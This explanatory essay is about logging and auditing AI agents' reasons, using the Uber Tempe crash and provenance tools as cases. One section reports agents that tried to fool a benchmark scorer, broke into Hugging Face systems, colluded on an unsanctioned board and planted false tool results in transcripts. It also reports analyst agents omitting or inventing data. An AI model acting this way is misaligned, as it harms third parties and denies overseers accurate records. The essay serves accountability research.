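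A counterfactual alone gives less information. In another version of the case, April's mother bribed the university to admit her, and the program reports that it would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. The bribe might count against April's character, or it might only cancel the value of her degree, as an undercutting defeater would. Herbert could accept one of these reasons and reject the other, but he can't tell from the counterfactual which role the bribe played.

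Baum and colleagues accept that a driving emergency may leave no time to explain the intended action to a person who could take over. Full automation may then be permissible, even if nobody is directly responsible for the result. They also allow a simpler model to approximate the reasons of a system too complex to inspect. This is risky because, if the stated reasons are not faithful, a person who relies on them is weighing considerations that played no part in the system's recommendation.

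### Convincing reasons for wrong decisions

The same reasons may help one person disagree with an agent and persuade another to defer to it. Kaufman and colleagues report that explanations reduced over-reliance on AI in some studies and increased it in others. They also describe a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway.

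These findings are compatible with the sharp loss of confidence in the driving experiment if the effect of a reason depends on whether the listener can check it. Anyone watching the video could see that the supposed cyclist was a pedestrian. Herbert can check April's experience against her application, but he can't easily check a claim that people like her soon leave. A fluent sentence making that claim might well change his mind whether or not it is true.

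The driving experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it tested bad reasons for driving that was always correct. The danger for Herbert is that a bad decision will come with a good-sounding reason. The ratings that Gyevnar and colleagues collected can't settle it either, since people can be satisfied with an explanation that leads them to approve a mistake.

A designer can reduce the risk by showing the evidence beside each reason and marking any premise that has no evidence. Having people write down their own judgement before they see the recommendation may also help. Herbert could recognise a disagreement only because he had already ranked the applicants.

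The designer can measure whether the reasons help in a particular job. The shop could give its employees a mixture of correct and incorrect refund proposals, some with reasons and some without, and count how many of each they approve. Suppose the employees stop 40 of 100 incorrect refunds when the proposals come without reasons and 30 of 100 when they come with them, while approving correct refunds equally often. Showing the reasons would then do harm, even if the employees rated them highly.

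## Using the record after an accident or a disputed decision

A shop can test hundreds of refund proposals before deciding whether to show its employees the reasons. After an accident, an investigator has one decision to examine and already knows how it turned out, so it is easy to blame the agent for something it couldn't have known. Working through the record in a fixed order helps to avoid this:

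1. Confirm that the record is complete and that nobody has altered it.
2. Rebuild what the agent had observed when it decided, leaving out anything it learned later.
3. Check each premise against evidence from a source other than the agent.
4. Follow the links from the observations towards the action, and find the first step that nothing supports.
5. Ask whether the agent had a better-supported option.

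Suppose the car that hit the object on the icy road has a hash-chained log that shows no changes. When the car decided to brake, it had readings for its speed and the object's distance but none for grip. A nearby weather station had recorded frost, so the logged step "the road is dry" was false. That step was also the first one without support, because its evidence field is empty.

The ice limited braking to 2 m/s², so by then the car couldn't have stopped in time. But if it had noticed the freezing temperature earlier and slowed from 12 to 11.5 m/s, it would have needed only

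11.5 × 0.5 + 11.5²/(2 × 2) ≈ 38.8 m,

and it had 40 m. The investigator may therefore have to look at decisions made before the one in dispute.

A link's reliability also depends on how it got into the record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what language-model agents do, calls a link "instrumented" if the software running the agent logged it, "inferred" if a person or model worked it out afterwards, and "declared" if the agent reported it about itself. The survey treats declared links as the weakest. A link taken from an agent's written reasoning is declared, even if the log containing it is intact. A log can show that one agent sent another a message, but a person or model has to infer that the outcome would have been different without it.

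### The Tempe crash

Gilpin's simulation is based on a crash on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with Uber's automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

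Uber gave the investigators data from the whole trip. The investigators compared it with data from the Volvo's own control modules, and the two records of the vehicle's movements matched. They could not check the classifications this way, because only Uber's software had produced them.

The table shows how that software interpreted the woman as the SUV approached at about 20 m/s.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
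|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's path |
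| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

At 1.5 s before impact, the SUV's software planned to steer round the woman on the right. At 1.2 s, that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency but suppressed braking for one second. At 0.2 s, it sounded an alert and began to slow the SUV gradually. The operator took the wheel at 0.02 s, and the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph (17 m/s).

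The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as a vehicle's usual goal of following its lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. An object classified as "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as static. As the woman walked across the road, the software ignored her previous movement each time it reclassified her.

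The system's first unsupported step came 5.2 s before impact. At 5.6 s, it had wrongly classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, but that classification was based on a radar detection, and the radar had also estimated her speed. At 5.2 s, according to the NTSB, the system couldn't determine the object's velocity, yet it predicted that the object would stay where it was. This is like treating a belief marked OUT in a truth maintenance system as false, when OUT means only that the belief has no current support.

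### What else the car could have done

The final report puts the first detection at 5.6 seconds before impact, slightly later than the six seconds used earlier for the same crash. The SUV was then about 108 m away, and gentle braking would still have prevented the impact.

It could still have stopped 2.6 s before impact, when it had about 50 m left. Uber's system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 s to reach the maximum. Starting at 20 m/s, the SUV would have travelled

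20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 ≈ 26 m

while the braking built up, and another 16 m before it stopped. The total of 42 m is within the 50 m available. By 1.2 s before impact, only about 22 m remained, and a stop within the system's limits needed about 40 m.

The SUV could brake harder than the limits allowed. Police determined that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road. Full braking 1.2 s before impact would have stopped it in about 21 m if the brakes had responded instantly. Because brakes take time to respond, the SUV would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly. The system was not designed to brake at full force when that would only make a collision less severe. Uber changed this after the crash.

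Volvo simulated what the SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking would have done if Uber's system hadn't switched it off. The SUV avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the investigators its later software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This claim is weaker evidence because Uber's engineers knew about the crash when they changed the software.

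### What the logs left unexplained

The logs showed when the car detected the woman, how it classified her and when it identified the danger, but answering most "why" questions required another source.

| Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|
| When did the car first detect her? | Log |
| Did a sensor fail? | Log (the system reported no failures) |
| Why did the predicted path keep returning to "static"? | The system's design |
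| Why did the car suppress braking for a second? | Uber's statement that it feared false alarms |
| Why was Volvo's emergency braking off? | Statements by Uber and Volvo about radar interference and conflicting brake commands |
| Why did "vehicle" become "other"? | No reason in the published timeline |
| Did the planner consider slowing down before 1.5 s? | No list of options in the published timeline |

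Investigators could have answered the last two questions directly from a record of reasons, provided the classifier had stored the measurements behind each label and the planner had stored its options. The record could also have cited the rule for suppressing braking, with its justification and the name of whoever approved it. Investigators could then have compared the reason engineers wrote before the crash with the company's later account.

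Uber's suppression rule also assumed that the operator would recognise an emergency and take over, but the system gave her no alert when it began suppressing braking. Video shows that she looked towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had placed her phone, for 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads. She looked there again from six seconds to about one second before the impact. A record containing the premise "the operator is watching the road" would have had an empty evidence field, although a camera inside the SUV was recording her.

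Investigators checked the operator's account in the same way. She told them she had been using the driving system's tablet moments before the crash, but its data contained no interaction in the last 19 minutes. Those data couldn't show where she was looking, so investigators also needed the camera footage.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Even a perfect record of the car's reasons would not have shown that the operator was distracted, so a company also needs records of how people supervise the agent. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars its accident reports from use as evidence in civil actions for damages, so a court has to settle liability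 separately.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

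The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 had used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

Testing whether transcripts are complete requires an outside record to compare them with, and the researchers used the message board. They took 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. METR estimates that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts had parts missing, so the dataset covered slightly more than 90% of that activity.

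The agents had altered some of the evidence by putting false tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one of them, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones. The automated search also missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

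By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way, but they couldn't rule it out. Saving a copy of each message as it arrived, somewhere the agents couldn't reach, would have removed this doubt.

### Inferring the agents' motive

OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity benchmark in which each had to break into a piece of test software using one specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into this way. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer instead.

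The agents might have attacked Hugging Face to steal answers or to learn how the scorer worked. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning about the scorer. The researchers traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, then compared the messages with those agents' reasoning. A joint effort to fool the scorer had accounted for most of the message board's activity in the days before, and the attack grew out of that effort. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so legitimate solutions would have been of little use to them.

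The agents' reasoning also showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the group's work would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

Much of the agents' effort was based on a mistaken belief. After reading a paper about the benchmark, they thought the scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had used the permitted weakness. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, but the belief still helps explain what the agents did.

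The first unsupported step came earlier, when agents moved from "this task is impossible" to "I may pass it another way". Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, so reporting that the task couldn't be done was the better-supported option. Some agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. One language model that helped with the analysis excused an agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's code partly because other agents had approved it. A permissions field that named the source of each approval would have shown that this approval came from agents with no authority over Hugging Face.

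### How confident METR was

The researchers couldn't test the stated motive by changing the reason and running the agent again, because about 95% of the agents were instances of an internal OpenAI model that they couldn't query. They had a lot of consistent text, much of it from agents that seemed unconcerned about anyone reading their reasoning. That makes the stated motive believable, but it doesn't show that each agent acted for the reasons it wrote.

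The researchers also couldn't read all the evidence themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and write more than a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early version of a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers could not be sure of detecting lies in its analysis.

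METR is therefore less confident in this account than in its findings about simpler incidents. Outsiders can check only part of it because OpenAI limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

The causes in training are also still unknown. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had learned to collaborate in some situations, but the agreed scope did not cover whether this had contributed to the misbehaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

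### Tools for tracing a claim to its evidence

Investigators in both cases had to connect conclusions to evidence themselves. Software can make some of these connections. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a program that runs alongside a coding agent and builds a graph of the agent's session. A reviewer can start from the agent's final claim and follow links back to the files, commands and tests behind it.

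The bottom layer of LEDGER's graph contains the original messages, tool calls and results, which ordinary code extracts and indexes. A language model groups these entries into steps and larger phases, and adds links with labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". The extracted entries are therefore much more reliable than the links above them. Reviewers can open the original entries with one click. LEDGER also logs how it built the graph, so they can check whether a gap comes from the agent or from LEDGER.

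In one example, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, to find a shortest path that visits certain points in order. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing points, corrected its function and ran a second test. Its final message mentioned only one passing test run. The recorded graph showed that the first run had tested the order of the visits and the second had tested the correction, so a reviewer could see what each run supported.

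Kim and colleagues describe only this example and a data analysis, and they didn't measure whether the graph helps reviewers find more errors. They call the graph an audit aid and warn that its links may be wrong or may change if LEDGER rebuilds it. An investigator can use the graph to decide where to look, but should cite the original entries as evidence.

LEDGER works out the support afterwards. A stricter approach is to refuse any claim that lacks support when the agent writes it. Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, adapts a method from safety certification, where engineers submit a structured argument that a system meets its requirements. A language model drafts the argument as a graph of claims, rules, evidence, assumptions and inferences. Ordinary code then accepts the graph only if it meets five conditions:

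- Every claim has at least one piece of evidence or carries the label "assumption", which requires a person's approval.
- All the evidence comes from authorised sources.
- The graph includes every check that the rules require.
- Conflicts between claims appear openly as objections.
- Every part that a model generated is linked to the model version, the prompt version, the retrieved documents and any human edits.

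If the graph fails, the code lists the faults, and the model or a person revises the graph. The last condition uses PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for describing provenance. PROV links things such as documents to the activities that used or produced them and to the people or programs responsible. An auditor can query these links to find which model drafted a claim and who approved it.

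If Uber's software had used such a graph, the claim "the object is static" would have needed either evidence or a person's approval as an assumption. Nobody can approve an assumption while a car is travelling at 20 m/s, so the approval would have had to come earlier, when engineers wrote the rule that an unknown object without a history is static. Reviewing that rule would have given them a chance to ask what happens when the object is a person crossing the road.

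The paper offers worked examples but no experiment. Its required format, like others, can't ensure that the evidence supports the claim. The algorithm saves the argument only once it passes, but an investigator would also want the rejected drafts, because a model that needed six attempts to find acceptable evidence may have chosen the conclusion first.

It is hard to tell how well any of these tools would serve an investigator. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works, including 26 benchmarks and datasets, and found no benchmark that covers the whole chain of provenance, from the original evidence through the agent's memory and tools to the final action. A benchmark may test one link, such as whether a source supports a claim or whether a tool call was safe. They also found that few of the systems they reviewed were reported to protect the log against later changes. They chose the works by following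 citations from fifteen starting points and did not have a second person independently check their classifications, so they may have missed a suitable benchmark.

### Duties to log and duties to explain

A rule that requires a company to log events doesn't necessarily require it to give reasons. Moghaddam notes that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk systems, including record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The EU has since postponed the start of these requirements.

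A log for a benefits decision might show that the system read an applicant's file at 10:02, calculated a score at 10:03 and rejected her at 10:04. She could use the log to confirm that the system had read the right file. To dispute the decision, she would also need to know which fact counted against her and which rule made it relevant.

The UK's National Physical Laboratory recommends that investigators be able to query an automated vehicle's decision-making system after an incident. It also says the system's decisions should be explainable, and that the system should store key data from before, during and after an accident. Omeiza and Kunze quote this advice in *2.8 Explainability* from a Law Commission consultation paper, but point out that the paper doesn't give comprehensive requirements. They also find existing rules on explanation, such as the "right to explanation" associated with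 the EU's data protection law, too general for vehicle designers to work from.

The Tempe data would have largely met the storage part of that recommendation, because they covered the whole trip and investigators could replay them. Meeting the part about explainable decisions would have required the reasons missing from the logs.

Who can read the records is a separate problem from what they contain. The NTSB investigates under a mandate from Congress and decides what to publish. METR worked by agreement with OpenAI, which set the dates in scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. A company that wants outsiders to trust its records could agree in advance who may read them after an incident.
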